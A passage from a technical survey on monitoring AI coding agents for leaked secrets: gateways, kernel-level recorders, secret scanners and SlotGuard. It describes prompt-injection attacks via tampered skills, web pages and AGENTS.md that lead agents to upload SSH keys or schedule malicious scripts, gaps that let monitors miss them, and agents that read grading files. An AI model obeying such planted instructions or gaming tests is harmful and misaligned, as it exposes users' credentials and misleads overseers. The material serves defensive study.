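A gateway records only the traffic that reaches it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists several other routes to a model, including resellers, private relays and models that run on the laptop, and notes that most agents can switch between routes with one environment variable. A local model is less of a concern because the text doesn't go to an outside provider. A relay with an innocuous name is more worrying because the organisation may not recognise it as a route to a model.

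Administrators can close some of these routes. Anthropic says that from version 2.1.285, managed settings can make Claude Code refuse any model address except the organisation's gateway. A gateway can also record requests made with subscription logins, which went unrecorded in the study by Hou and colleagues. If a developer has a saved Claude login and the administrator sets only the gateway's address, Claude Code still sends its model requests through the gateway. These settings apply only to Claude Code, so another agent on the same laptop needs its own settings.

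For agents that don't accept a gateway address, Coder's *AI Gateway Proxy* combines the two methods. It decrypts traffic to the AI providers it supports, such as GitHub Copilot, and passes the requests to the gateway. It lets all other traffic through unread, which keeps the developer's personal browsing private, but it would also have missed the direct uploads to Google's storage servers that cereblab observed.

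Some of Claude Code's own traffic bypasses the gateway too. Its web-fetching tool connects directly to the sites it visits, as McCanna's capture shows, and Anthropic documents two checks that always go straight to `api.anthropic.com`. One of them determines whether a faster mode is available. If a firewall forces everyone through the gateway by blocking direct access to that address, the faster mode can report a connection error while ordinary model requests still work.

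## Recording in the operating system: AgentSight, AgentSpy and AgentLoupe

Transcripts, hooks and model gateways can record that the agent ran `migrate.py`, but none of them records that the script opened `.env`. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that this gap can hide. An attacker adds one line to a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The line tells the agent to refresh a cache by running `sync_cache.sh`. The agent's transcript records a single successful shell command, but the script uploaded the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other machines, to a stranger's server before doing the work the developer expected.

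A script normally has to go through the operating system to open a file or contact a server, so a recorder there can log both. AgentSight, AgentSpy and AgentLoupe are research systems that record agents at this level. AgentSight and AgentLoupe also capture what the agent sends to the model.

### System calls, process trees and eBPF

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, processes and network connections. Programs access these through system calls. On Linux, `openat` opens a file, `execve` starts a program and `connect` contacts another machine. In the log of the tampered skill, the transfer program `curl` opens the key file `id_rsa` and then connects to the stranger's server.

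A log of every system call on a laptop would also include calls from the browser and the mail program. A recorder picks out the agent's calls by following the process tree. Each process has a parent, so if the agent starts a shell and the shell starts Python to run `migrate.py`, the recorder can trace Python back to the agent.

Recorders on Linux often collect these events with eBPF. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) summarises how it works. The recorder attaches a small program to an event, such as a file being opened. Before the kernel accepts the program, the kernel's verifier checks that it will finish and use memory safely. The kernel then runs the program each time the event occurs. The program can keep information between events in tables called maps, and it sends its records to the rest of the recorder through a fixed-size queue called a ring buffer.

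### Reading a request before encryption

System calls alone can't show what the agent sent to the model, because the agent encrypts its requests before handing them to the kernel. AgentSight and AgentLoupe therefore also place probes on the encryption library inside the agent's process. One probe copies the readable text of a request as it enters a function such as `SSL_write`, which encrypts it. Another copies the reply after `SSL_read` decrypts it. Unlike an intercepting proxy, this method doesn't need a forged certificate or a change to the agent's network settings.

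The probe does have to find the function, which was easy in early versions of Claude Code because they used a separate, standard library. According to eunomia's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026), a post by AgentSight's developers, Claude Code later became a single 213-megabyte program with the library built in and the function names removed, so standard probes had nothing to attach to. The project's current documentation, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, describes a recorder that finds the built-in library itself when it starts the agent. Another change to Claude Code could break this again, so a team should test the capture with a dummy password after each update, as with a gateway.

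### AgentSight: matching replies to actions

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, introduced this combination of probes for AI agents in August 2025. Their aim was to connect what the model asked for with what then happened on the machine. AgentSight uses three clues:

- **Process tree:** it keeps only events from the agent and its descendants, and discards the rest inside the kernel.
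- **Time:** it looks for events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model reply.
- **Arguments:** it compares file names, web addresses and commands in the reply with those in the system calls.

In the example session, the reply to request 5 contains the command `python migrate.py`, and moments later the kernel starts Python with the same argument, so AgentSight can link the two. The reply never mentions `.env`, so argument matching can't link it to the opening of that file. The process tree still connects the opening to the agent, because the process that opened the file descends from the agent.

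A second language model then checks the combined trace for problems. Zheng and colleagues tested this on an agent they had asked to build a C project. The project's README led the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack. In another case, the model detected that a research agent kept repeating the same faulty web search. A third trace, of six Claude Code subagents working together, had 3,153 events after merging and showed that the subagents sometimes blocked each other by locking files.

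These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often it raises false alarms on ordinary sessions. If the second model runs on a provider's servers, sending it the trace may also expose the database password to yet another company. Bühler and colleagues add that an attacker's text in a trace can mislead a model that reads it.

AgentSight slowed Claude Code by 3.4 per cent when it explored a repository, 4.9 per cent when it wrote code and 0.4 per cent when it compiled a project. The average is 2.9 per cent, which the paper's summary gives as "less than 3%". Each task's figure comes from three runs with the recorder and three without. The code-writing task took about 23 seconds and the difference was 1.1 seconds, which could easily come from ordinary variation in the model's response time.

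### The example session in a system trace

A recorder with both kinds of probe would capture these events, among many others:

| Recorded event | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The agent's process opens `settings.py` | the agent had access to the API key |
| The next request contains the text of `settings.py` | the agent sent the API key |
| The agent starts a shell, which starts Python with `migrate.py` | the script ran on the agent's behalf |
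| Python opens `.env` | the script had access to the password and the payment key |
| Python connects to the database server | the script contacted that server |
| Request 6 contains the error message | the agent sent the password |

Only the fourth row is missing from the agent's own read events, but it doesn't show that the provider received the payment key. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) points out that a file-open event records that the file was opened and in what mode, but not which bytes the program then read. Even proof that the script read the whole file wouldn't show that the provider received the key, because the script printed only one of the file's two secrets.

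Only the captured requests can settle the question. An investigator would search every request sent after the file was opened, including those from subagents, and find the password in request 6 and the payment key in none of them. As with Claude Code's exported request bodies, the key's absence is good evidence only if the capture is complete. The investigator also has to allow for encoding, since a search for the exact key would miss a copy the agent had encoded.

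Like a destination log, the trace lists the servers that Python contacted, so an unfamiliar address would be a reason to replace the payment key.

### AgentSpy: rules for a test environment

AgentSpy, published in October 2026, starts the agent in its own small virtual machine. It is better suited to testing a skill or a model before developers use it than to monitoring their laptops. AgentSpy supports two analyses. One uses system calls recorded by auditd, Linux's built-in audit system, and network traffic recorded by a monitor called Zeek. The other uses Falco, a security monitor that collects events through eBPF. AgentSpy does not capture the readable text of requests, so it can't show whether a secret reached the model.

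The Falco analysis applies fixed rules to single system calls. They cover four kinds of behaviour:

- reading credentials and secrets
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's workspace
- running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges
- contacting servers that are not on the task's list of permitted hosts

The tampered skill breaks one of these rules when `curl` opens the private key and another when `curl` connects to the stranger's server. Each alert lists the process and the call that triggered it, so a person can check why it was raised without relying on a model's judgement.

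Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on five malicious scripts, one for each type of attack: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. They ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of them. The four it missed were all runs of the backdoor, which changed a setting inside the workspace and contacted nobody. AgentSpy raised no alert in the 32 runs without an attack. With only one script per type of attack, these results are weak evidence of how well it would detect other backdoors or other kinds of theft.

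The example session would probably get past these rules too. AgentSpy permits reads inside the workspace, which contains `.env`, and connections to the model provider, which receives the password. It might raise an alert about the database server if nobody had listed it, but that connection is harmless, and a team investigating it would miss the actual exposure.

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the transcripts and system calls of 4,047 agent sessions, some of which included attacks. They scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Falco's standard rules, written for servers, scored about 0.57. AgentSpy did much better, possibly because it replaces those rules with its own, though the two studies used different attacks.

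King and colleagues also compared how well detectors work with each type of record. When an attack quietly copied credentials into a log file, detectors averaged 0.98 with system calls and 0.59 with the transcript and other application data. When an attack planted misleading references in retrieved text, they averaged 0.70 with system calls and 0.91 with application data. A security team that replaces its transcripts with kernel events would lose evidence that helps detect the second kind of attack.

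### AgentSpy: a graph of commands, files and hosts

AgentSpy's other analysis looks for unusual behaviour that breaks no rule. It reduces each run to a star-shaped graph. The centre stands for the whole run, and each point around it is a command, a file or a host, with a count of how often the agent or its child processes used it. For the example session, the graph would include a point for reading `.env` but wouldn't show which process read the file or when. An investigator would have to find that in the system call log.

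To compare two runs *a* and *b*, AgentSpy first turns the counts for each type of resource into proportions. It then computes

sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ min(*p*ₐ, *p*_b) / Σ max(*p*ₐ, *p*_b)

where *p*ₐ and *p*_b are a resource's shares in the two runs and the sums cover all resources of that type. Suppose that five sixths of the connections in one run go to host X and one sixth to host Y, while another run divides its connections equally. The smaller shares add up to 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 and the larger ones to 5/6 + 1/2 = 4/3, so the similarity is 0.5. AgentSpy averages the results for commands, files and hosts.

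The researchers ran 77 tasks three times each with Codex and three different models. In 92.2 per cent of comparisons, sets of runs of the same task were more similar than sets that included another task. This was a fairly easy test, because they paired each task with the one whose skill instructions differed most from its own. A real leak may add only one file to an otherwise normal run, which would hardly change the score.

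Two of the researchers read the graphs for 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. In 16 of them (18 per cent), the agent did something unrelated to the task, most often contacting a service it had no reason to use. In six, all with the same model, it read the files used for grading. In 15 (17 per cent), it reached the result without using the guidance in the skill. The tests detected none of this because they checked only the result.

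Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown, but their experiment could have detected only a large one. They ran each of 12 tasks ten times with monitoring and ten times without, and the agent's own running time varied widely. For one task, the median time was 141 seconds with Falco and 107 without, but even that difference was not statistically significant.

### Two agents at once

AgentSight's time window works best when only one agent is active. Suppose a developer has two agents working on separate copies of the project, and within the same half second both receive replies with instructions to run `python migrate.py`. Both scripts fall within the window, and both match the command. If the agents are separate programs, the process tree distinguishes them. But Wong and Chen note that a subagent may share a process with the agent that started it, in which case the tree can't distinguish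 them either.

A wrong match can be worse than none. If the recorder attributes agent B's reading of `.env` to agent A, an investigator will search A's requests, find no password and conclude that nothing leaked. Wong and Chen's own system, ExecWeave, therefore links a command to a process only if exactly one process fits, and otherwise leaves the match unresolved. In their tests with artificial events, ExecWeave did not guess when the recorder saw several matching processes, but it still linked a command to the wrong process when the recorder missed the right one and a similar one was the only candidate left.

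King and colleagues avoid the matching problem by giving each session its own recorder and its own container, an isolated environment with its own processes. They ran three sessions at once in ten trials, and none of the 8,240 recorded events ended up in another session's log. This is probably the best arrangement for agents that an organisation runs on its own servers. But King and colleagues exclude agents built into code editors, which many developers use, and a container doesn't separate the subagents within a session.

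### AgentLoupe: labels instead of time windows

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) presents the third system. The paper begins with an attack that time windows can't handle. An attacker gets an agent to write a malicious script and schedule it to run every hour. An hour later, after the agent has exited, the system's scheduler runs the script, which gives the attacker control of a shell. AgentSight follows only the agent's descendants, and the scheduler isn't one of them. The delay is also far longer than the half-second time window.

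AgentLoupe attaches a label to the activity itself:

1. When the probe on the encryption library recognises a new prompt, the eBPF program gives the sending thread a number, the `chain_id`.
2. Any process that the thread starts inherits the number.
3. When a process with a number writes a file, the file gets the number too.
4. A process that later opens or runs the file takes the number from it. Network connections pass it on in a similar way.

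Every recorded event carries a session number, so the recorder can group events without comparing their times or text. In the scheduled attack, the script kept the number of the session that wrote it, and the scheduler's process picked up that number when it opened the script.

If every file passed its number to every later reader, much of the machine would soon appear to belong to one session. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new number with each independent prompt and records a link to the old one. It also blocks and logs any attempt to replace one session's number with another's.

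In the example session, Python would inherit a number from the agent, and the event for opening `.env` would carry it. A second agent running as a separate program would have a different number, even if it ran the same command at the same moment. The number identifies a chain of activity, which can cover several requests. In the scheduled attack, the chain covered five exchanges with the model, so an investigator would still have to read the requests to find request 6. The number also shows only that an event was connected to a session, so it can't replace a search of the requests for the payment key.

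Bao and colleagues demonstrated AgentLoupe on two cases with Claude Code. For the scheduled attack, it logged 165 entries and traced the final network connection back to the original request. In the other case, one session wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that agents read for guidance, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file, using 126 log entries. The researchers argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both links, but leave a direct comparison on such cases for future work. They also haven't measured how often labels are wrong or missing, and report no test with several agents running at once.

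Cui and colleagues use similar labels in Agent-Warden, which doesn't read model requests. In all 30 test runs of each configuration, a label on a file correctly connected the agent to an unrelated program that read the file later. But the labels exist only in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts and sometimes when it runs short of memory. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in memory, in eBPF maps, so a restart would presumably erase them too, but a scheduled task would survive.

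### Truncated requests

The verifier limits each eBPF program's stack to 512 bytes, far too little to hold a model request. AgentLoupe uses separate buffers, but still limits each captured piece of encrypted traffic to about 128 kibibytes. It passes the pieces to the rest of the recorder through a 64-mebibyte ring buffer.

Most of the Claude Code requests that Pye captured were larger than that. If an agent passed a 250-kilobyte request to the encryption library in one call, AgentLoupe would keep only about half of it, and the missing part might include the newest tool output. AgentLoupe marks such records as truncated and notes when it has lost bytes. An investigator has to check those marks before concluding that a secret was never sent. The password in the captured half proves that the agent tried to send it, but the payment key could have been in the half that was lost.

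The recorder also has to parse the traffic's format. Bao and colleagues describe how AgentLoupe reassembles ordinary web requests and streamed replies. Codex's persistent connection uses a different format, so a team that uses Codex should test whether its recorder can read it.

### Privileges, platforms and cost

AgentSight's eBPF probes need administrator rights, but the agent can run as an ordinary user, which makes it harder for a misled agent to interfere with the recorder. According to eunomia-bpf, AgentSight saves its database in the current directory by default. That will often be the project the agent is working on, so a team should move the database somewhere the agent can't access. The database can contain prompts, replies and request headers, so it is as sensitive as a gateway's full log.

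The eBPF recording works only on Linux. On macOS and Windows, AgentSight reads the agents' own session files, and it does the same for Cursor, whose traffic it can't interpret. On Linux, its live view falls back to session files and snapshots of running processes if it lacks the necessary permissions. The display may still look complete, but the parts taken from session files have the same gaps as the agent's own log. Many developers work on Macs, so a company may be able to use eBPF recording only on its Linux workstations and servers.

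Recording system calls also produces a lot of data. King and colleagues recorded about 3,500 events per session, or roughly 14 million in all. That is slightly more than Elastic's hooks logged in two months. Most of these system-call events are routine, such as Python opening its own library files.

The measured slowdowns are hard to compare because each team used different tasks:

| System | Workload | Slowdown |
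|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues | three Claude Code tasks, 3 runs each | 0.4 to 4.9% |
| AgentSight, by Bao and colleagues | three Claude Code tasks, 5 runs each | 1.7 to 4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | the same three tasks, 5 runs each | 4.5 to 8.0% |
| AgentSpy | 12 Codex tasks, 10 runs each | no significant difference |
| Agent-Warden | artificial bursts of file and process activity, 90 rounds | 0.2 to 3.5% |
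| ExecWeave's portable collector | three fixed workloads without a model, 10 or 30 pairs of runs | 62 to 409% |

ExecWeave's portable collector, in the last row, is the only one that doesn't use eBPF. It repeatedly checks which processes and connections exist, so it also runs on Windows and macOS, but it misses those that start and end between checks. It also can't identify which process changed a file. Most of AgentLoupe's extra time on the compilation task came from passing labels along, since capture alone made no measurable difference. A delay of this size won't be noticeable when an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, but it may be in a long build with thousands of short processes.

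## Detecting sensitive data on its way to the model: secret scanners and SlotGuard

An investigator who searches captured requests for the database password must already know it. To find exposures that nobody has reported, a security team needs a detector, a program that recognises secrets it has never seen before. A detector can search records after a session or check text before the agent sends it to the provider.

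### How secrets enter the context

In the example session, one secret arrives through a file read and another through command output. Command output is hard to avoid because agents depend on it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) explains that coding agents feed error messages, failing tests and logs back to the model so that it can revise its work. Developers also paste credentials into prompts, such as when they ask why a login fails.

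Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, found a less obvious route in a set of agent logs. During debugging, the agent had run `ps`, a command that lists running programs, often with the full command that started each one. One of those commands looked like this:

```
AZURE_OPENAI_KEY="${AZURE_OPENAI_KEY:-<key>}" uv run python experiment.py
```

The shell uses the part after `:-` as a fallback value if the variable is empty, and someone had typed a real key there. The agent was only checking what was running, but the key entered its context.

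A rule against reading `.env` therefore covers only one route. The same password can also reach the model through an error message, a process listing or a test log. Some password managers replace `.env` with a virtual file and ask the developer for permission whenever a program opens it. This would stop an agent that was only browsing the project, but the developer would have to let `migrate.py` open the file, and the script would still print the password. A check that covers all these routes has to scan the text sent to the model, whatever its source.

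### Skills that print credentials

The skills that agents load are another source of leaks. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026. Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed these to 3,156 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container that held fake credentials. They ran it three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions hidden in the material it processed. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

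They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1 per cent of the sample. They judged 83 of these to be malicious and attributed the other 437 to carelessness. The careless skills had 1,371 faults, of which 1,007 (73.5 per cent) involved printing or logging a credential, typically in a debugging statement that the developer had forgotten to remove. One skill for Google Workspace printed the tokens that gave access to the user's account. In an ordinary terminal, only the user would see these tokens, but an agent sends them on to the provider.

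Another 77 skills handled credentials insecurely in other ways, mostly by passing them as command-line arguments, where a process listing can pick them up.

It is less clear how often these leaks happen in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of the affected skills leak during normal execution, but they also classify 237 of the 520 as behaving normally on ordinary tasks and leaking only when they processed hostile text. The 3.1 per cent is a share of published skills, not of sessions, and many of those skills may have hardly any users. The code analysis could not follow a credential that a script had copied into another variable, so it may have missed some leaks.

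### What a detector looks for

**Known formats.** Many services issue keys with a recognisable beginning, such as `AKIA` for Amazon's cloud or `ghp_` for GitHub, and scanners have a pattern for each type. These patterns are usually precise, but whether they match can depend on the text around the key. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, placed artificial keys in twelve kinds of surrounding text. Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, found an Amazon key in `cfg = "AKIA..."` but missed it in `f(AKIA...)`. For six of the nine key types it recognised in the test, Gitleaks accepts a key only if a quotation mark, a space or one of a few other characters follows it. It misses these keys when a comma, closing bracket or ampersand follows, so it can overlook a key in the middle of a web address.

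This could matter for transcripts, which are JSON files. JSON puts a backslash before each quotation mark in a tool output. Mishra doesn't list the backslash among the acceptable characters, so the tested version, 8.21.2, might miss a quoted key in a raw transcript, though Mishra did not test this. A team can avoid the problem by decoding the JSON before scanning, but testing with a dummy key is a good idea either way.

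**Assignments.** Other patterns match a name that suggests a secret, such as `password` or `api_key`, followed by a value. They find passwords that have no fixed format, but they also flag harmless placeholders and can miss the database URL and the key in the process listing. A pattern for URLs with a user name and password would catch the database URL, but it also causes false alarms. In Mishra's test on real code, such a pattern flagged the same template from a project's documentation six times, although the template held only the words "username" and "password".

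**Randomness.** Keys are usually random, and scanners measure this with entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the fraction of the string's characters equal to *c*, and the sum covers each different character once. The word `password` has eight characters, with *s* appearing twice, so *H* = 6 × (1/8 × 3) + 2/8 × 2 = 2.75 bits per character. The random string `k7Qx2mVb` has eight different characters and scores 3 bits, the maximum for a string of that length. These scores are too close for entropy to be a good test for short passwords. Mishra's scanner applies it only to quoted strings of at least 20 characters.

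Long random strings are often harmless. A git commit identifier, for example, is normally 40 hexadecimal digits and looks much like a key. *Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that two rules meant for GitHub and GitLab tokens produced 72.4 per cent of all alarms in a large scan of public code. Many of those alarms came from commit identifiers or default configuration files. Agent transcripts contain many similar strings because every request and tool call has its own identifier.

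**Checking whether a key is live.** A scanner can test a suspected key by sending it to the service that issued it. If the key works, there is little doubt that it is real. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for MCP servers, of which 2,117 (about 9 per cent) were valid. The scanner must be able to reach the service over the network, so the check would probably fail for a database behind a company firewall. A key that no longer works may have been live when the agent sent it.

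**Local models.** No pattern can recognise that the name of a customer or an unannounced product is sensitive. A small language model on the developer's machine can judge such names without sending them to another company. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) lists secrets, personal details, organisation names, internal project names and proprietary code among the things to protect in a request. It also notes that hiding the employer's name achieves nothing if the provider already knows it from billing records.

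Xia and Park tested a local model on 30 file names. Rules alone found 40 per cent of the sensitive names and raised no false alarms. With the model added, the detector found all of them, but its published score implies that about one in six of its alarms was false.

### How accurate are they?

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real secrets that the detector finds. Wang and colleagues compared detectors on 97 suspected secrets from public projects, of which reviewers had judged 57 to be genuine:

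| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 78.8% | 46.4% |
| git-secrets | 70.6% | 64.3% |
| Whispers | 100% | 19.6% |
| SpectralOps | 71.0% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 72.2% | 92.9% |
| Argus | 96.4% | 94.6% |

Argus, the researchers' own system, uses several language model agents to examine a suspected secret. They first examine the string itself, including whether it contains a placeholder, then read the surrounding text, and finally check whether other files in the project use the value. For example, a private key is probably real if a payment script loads it, but probably not if only a test uses it.

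The comparison somewhat favours Argus because the team that built it also built the test set. All 97 cases also came from alarms raised by another scanner, TruffleHog, so the test omits secrets that TruffleHog overlooks, and the recall figures are probably too high. Argus would be awkward to use on Claude Code's transcripts because it sends each suspected secret to GPT-4o, exposing it to a second company.

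Gitleaks did much better in Mishra's test, finding 80 per cent of the artificial keys and raising no false alarms. Its recall rose to 90 per cent when Mishra gave one type of token a realistic internal structure. TruffleHog missed every Amazon access key that stood alone, but found them all when the matching secret key was in the same file. In a transcript, the two keys might be in different records.

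The test used 400 keys but only ten types, and each scanner found either all keys of a type or none. Mishra therefore counts ten observations instead of 400, and finds no significant difference in recall between the scanners. This is sensible, particularly since Mishra wrote the scanner with the highest recall. Testing scanners on the kinds of credentials its own developers use, in the format of its own logs, is more useful to a security team than a published ranking.

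### Fifty secrets in 100,000 records

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when real secrets are rare. Suppose a team scans 100,000 transcript records, 50 of which contain live secrets. The detector finds 90 per cent of the secrets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless records:

- real secrets found: 50 × 0.90 = 45
- false alarms: 99,950 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- share of alarms that are right: 45 / (45 + 1,000) ≈ 4 per cent

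These numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues saw something similar in practice. They randomly sampled 2,000 TruffleHog alarms from public code, and reviewers judged fewer than 3.4 per cent to be genuine.

Raising recall to 100 per cent would add only five correct alarms. The false-positive rate matters far more. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector must wrongly flag at most about one in 2,200 harmless records.

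Checking the flagged records a second time is an easier way to cut false alarms. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small model trained to separate real secrets from lookalikes that patterns had flagged scored 0.985 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A model that misjudged 1.5 per cent of each group would get that score. At that rate, the second check would keep about 44 of the 45 real secrets and 15 of the 1,000 false alarms, so about three quarters of the remaining alarms would be right.

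That is probably optimistic for transcripts, because the model's test set came from source code and contained equal numbers of secrets and lookalikes, 1,500 of each. General-purpose models may do much worse. GPT-4o's precision and recall in the Argus comparison imply that it accepted about half of the false cases as real, which would leave about 500 false alarms here.

Grouping identical strings also saves work, because an agent can repeat one token dozens of times, as Soei's transcripts showed.

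### What a team can do after a hit

When a scanner finds a credential in a finished transcript, the team can't take back what the provider has received, but it can get a new credential from the issuing service and cancel the old one. The team may then be able to tell from that service's log whether anyone used the old credential after the agent sent it.

The team can also trace where else the value went by searching for the exact string. This is much easier than finding the secret in the first place, because the search produces hardly any false alarms. It should cover other sessions, subagents' requests, exported telemetry and the project's files, and may also have to cover copies of the project elsewhere. After Chen and colleagues reported hardcoded credentials in skills, most of the developers removed them, but the same values remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories.

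A report that lists every secret the scanner found is a convenient target for a thief. A safer report gives the record's position and only the first few characters of each value.

### SlotGuard: replacing values before they leave

Scanning each tool output before the agent sends it to the model could prevent the exposure. Blocking every flagged output, however, would interrupt the developer whenever the detector raised a false alarm. If a session has 25 outputs and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of outputs, about 22 per cent of sessions would have at least one mistaken block, assuming the errors are independent.

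Xia and Park's system, SlotGuard, runs on the developer's machine between the agent and the provider. It replaces sensitive values in a request with stand-ins before letting the request through. When the model asks for an action that uses a stand-in, SlotGuard puts the real value back. A mistaken replacement often does no harm, because the command still runs with the original value.

For file paths, SlotGuard uses typed slots, which are labels that describe what they replace:

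```
/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf
[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf
```

The second line hides the user, the company and the subject of the document. It still shows that the document is a PDF in the project's `legal` folder, so the model can request the file. The provider can see this information too.

To keep the labels consistent, SlotGuard computes an identifier for each value *v* of type *t*:

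*u* = HMAC*ₖ*(*t* ‖ *v*)

HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret key, here *k*. SlotGuard creates a new key for every session, so the same path gets the same identifier throughout a session but a different one in the next. The key protects against guessing, like the salt in Soei's ledger. The numbered labels above are a readable form of these identifiers.

SlotGuard replaces each credential with a random string that has the same kind of prefix, length and characters, and reuses that string whenever the credential appears again. In the example session, the error message in request 6 would still contain a complete database URL, but with an invented password. A label such as `API_KEY` would be riskier for the task, because the model may treat the key as missing and try to fix that instead.

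A secret can also reappear in another form. One command may print the first half of a token and a later command the second half, or a script may build a URL that contains a password. For each session, SlotGuard keeps a graph that links a protected value to its fragments, to text that contains it and to simple variations. It finds these links through keywords and patterns, so it would miss a value described in other words.

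When the model requests a tool call, SlotGuard looks up the stand-ins in a local table and restores the real values if its checks succeed. It is supposed to reject labels that it never issued and paths that lead outside the permitted folders. Otherwise, a model could invent a label and access a file it has never seen.

### What the tests found

Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 artificial sessions. SlotGuard let none of them through. The strongest alternative, which replaced recognised secrets with typed labels, leaked 23.5 per cent.

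That gap comes entirely from credentials exposed in pieces. The alternative method leaked all 200 of them, which accounts for the full 23.5 per cent. Substitutes without the graph also leaked 200. The experiment therefore shows that linking fragments across turns helps when a secret appears in pieces. The researchers built one such case into every session, so the results don't show how often it happens in real work. If it is rare, a simpler tool might protect a team nearly as well.

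The results for the agent's work are more informative. Four models attempted the same 200 artificial tasks with each method:

| Model | Original text | Generic redaction | Typed labels | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| gpt-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

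Generic redaction makes the agent almost useless in this test because it replaces every path with a word such as `PATH`, so the model can't specify which file to open. Two of the models do as well with SlotGuard as with the original text, but DeepSeek fails about one in ten of the tasks it otherwise completes. In a smaller test, a much weaker local model completed 10 of 12 tasks with SlotGuard and all 12 with the original text.

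Xia and Park also adapted 160 items from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office and programming tasks. The models only had to choose the right file, not do the rest of the task. They succeeded on 87.5 to 95 per cent of the items with SlotGuard and on none with generic redaction. The items are four versions of each of 40 file references, so they provide less evidence than 160 independent items would.

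SlotGuard's rules take 14.4 microseconds for a typical turn, too little for a developer to notice. The optional local model that detects sensitive names takes 742 milliseconds. If an agent waited for it before each of 25 requests, the session would last almost 19 seconds longer. SlotGuard can run it in the background instead, but the agent might then send a sensitive name before the local model flags it.

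Rewriting can also affect how long the provider's model takes. DeepSeek averaged 4.7 seconds per task with SlotGuard and 1.3 seconds with typed labels, while Kimi was much faster with SlotGuard. The averages include repeated attempts, and Xia and Park could not determine what caused the differences.

### Where SlotGuard can fail

SlotGuard protects only what it detects, and Xia and Park don't claim that it detects everything. They tested it only on synthetic or replayed workloads, with secrets in places they had chosen. They did not compare it with established scanners such as Gitleaks, test it on real sessions or have anyone try to reconstruct the hidden values from context. SlotGuard handled 23 of 24 difficult inputs correctly. The exception was the path `/root/.ssh/id_rsa`, the usual location of an administrator's private SSH key.

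Restoring values also creates a risk. For example, hidden instructions in a web page might trick the agent into sending the API key to a stranger's server. The model receives only the substitute, but it can put that in a command, and SlotGuard may then insert the real key before the command runs. Xia and Park acknowledge that SlotGuard can't prevent this kind of theft. It is designed to protect secrets from a provider that does its job honestly but may store what it receives.

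A substitute may hide the fault the agent has to find. If `migrate.py` fails because the password contains an `@` that breaks the URL, a substitute without that character would make the URL look correct. The developer would have to notice this and look at the original error message.

SlotGuard's position also determines what the other records contain. A gateway log would hold the substitutes instead of the real secrets, so it would be much safer to store. But an investigator would need a saved copy of SlotGuard's table for the session to tell from that log which real key the agent had used, and the table contains every secret SlotGuard replaced. Xia and Park prefer to run SlotGuard inside the agent program, where it can distinguish a tool output from a prompt. It can also run at a gateway, but that would go against Anthropic's advice not to modify Claude Code's requests.

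### Keeping the key away from the agent

An organisation can avoid much of this detection problem if the agent never holds the credential. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a vault, a separate service that stores keys and makes authenticated calls for the agent. The agent's code names a connection, such as the company's issue tracker, and the vault adds the key and returns the result. In the paper's experiments, the agent's code completed these calls without receiving a reusable credential. The researchers tested this only in their own account, with connections they had set up for it.

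A vault protects only the credentials that a team moves into it. In the example session, `migrate.py` reads the database password from `.env` and connects by itself, so the team would first have to change the script. Even then, a misled agent could ask the vault to do something harmful, such as deleting records, with a key the agent can't see, so the vault also needs rules limiting which actions it carries out.

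## Reviewing finished sessions: OpenAI's internal monitor and public session logs

A secret scanner can find a password in a transcript but can't show whether the agent had a good reason to run the command that printed it. Judging that requires reading the whole session, from the developer's request to the agent's last message. OpenAI has a language model read its employees' coding sessions this way, and academic researchers have done the same with sessions that developers published on GitHub.

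### What OpenAI's monitor receives

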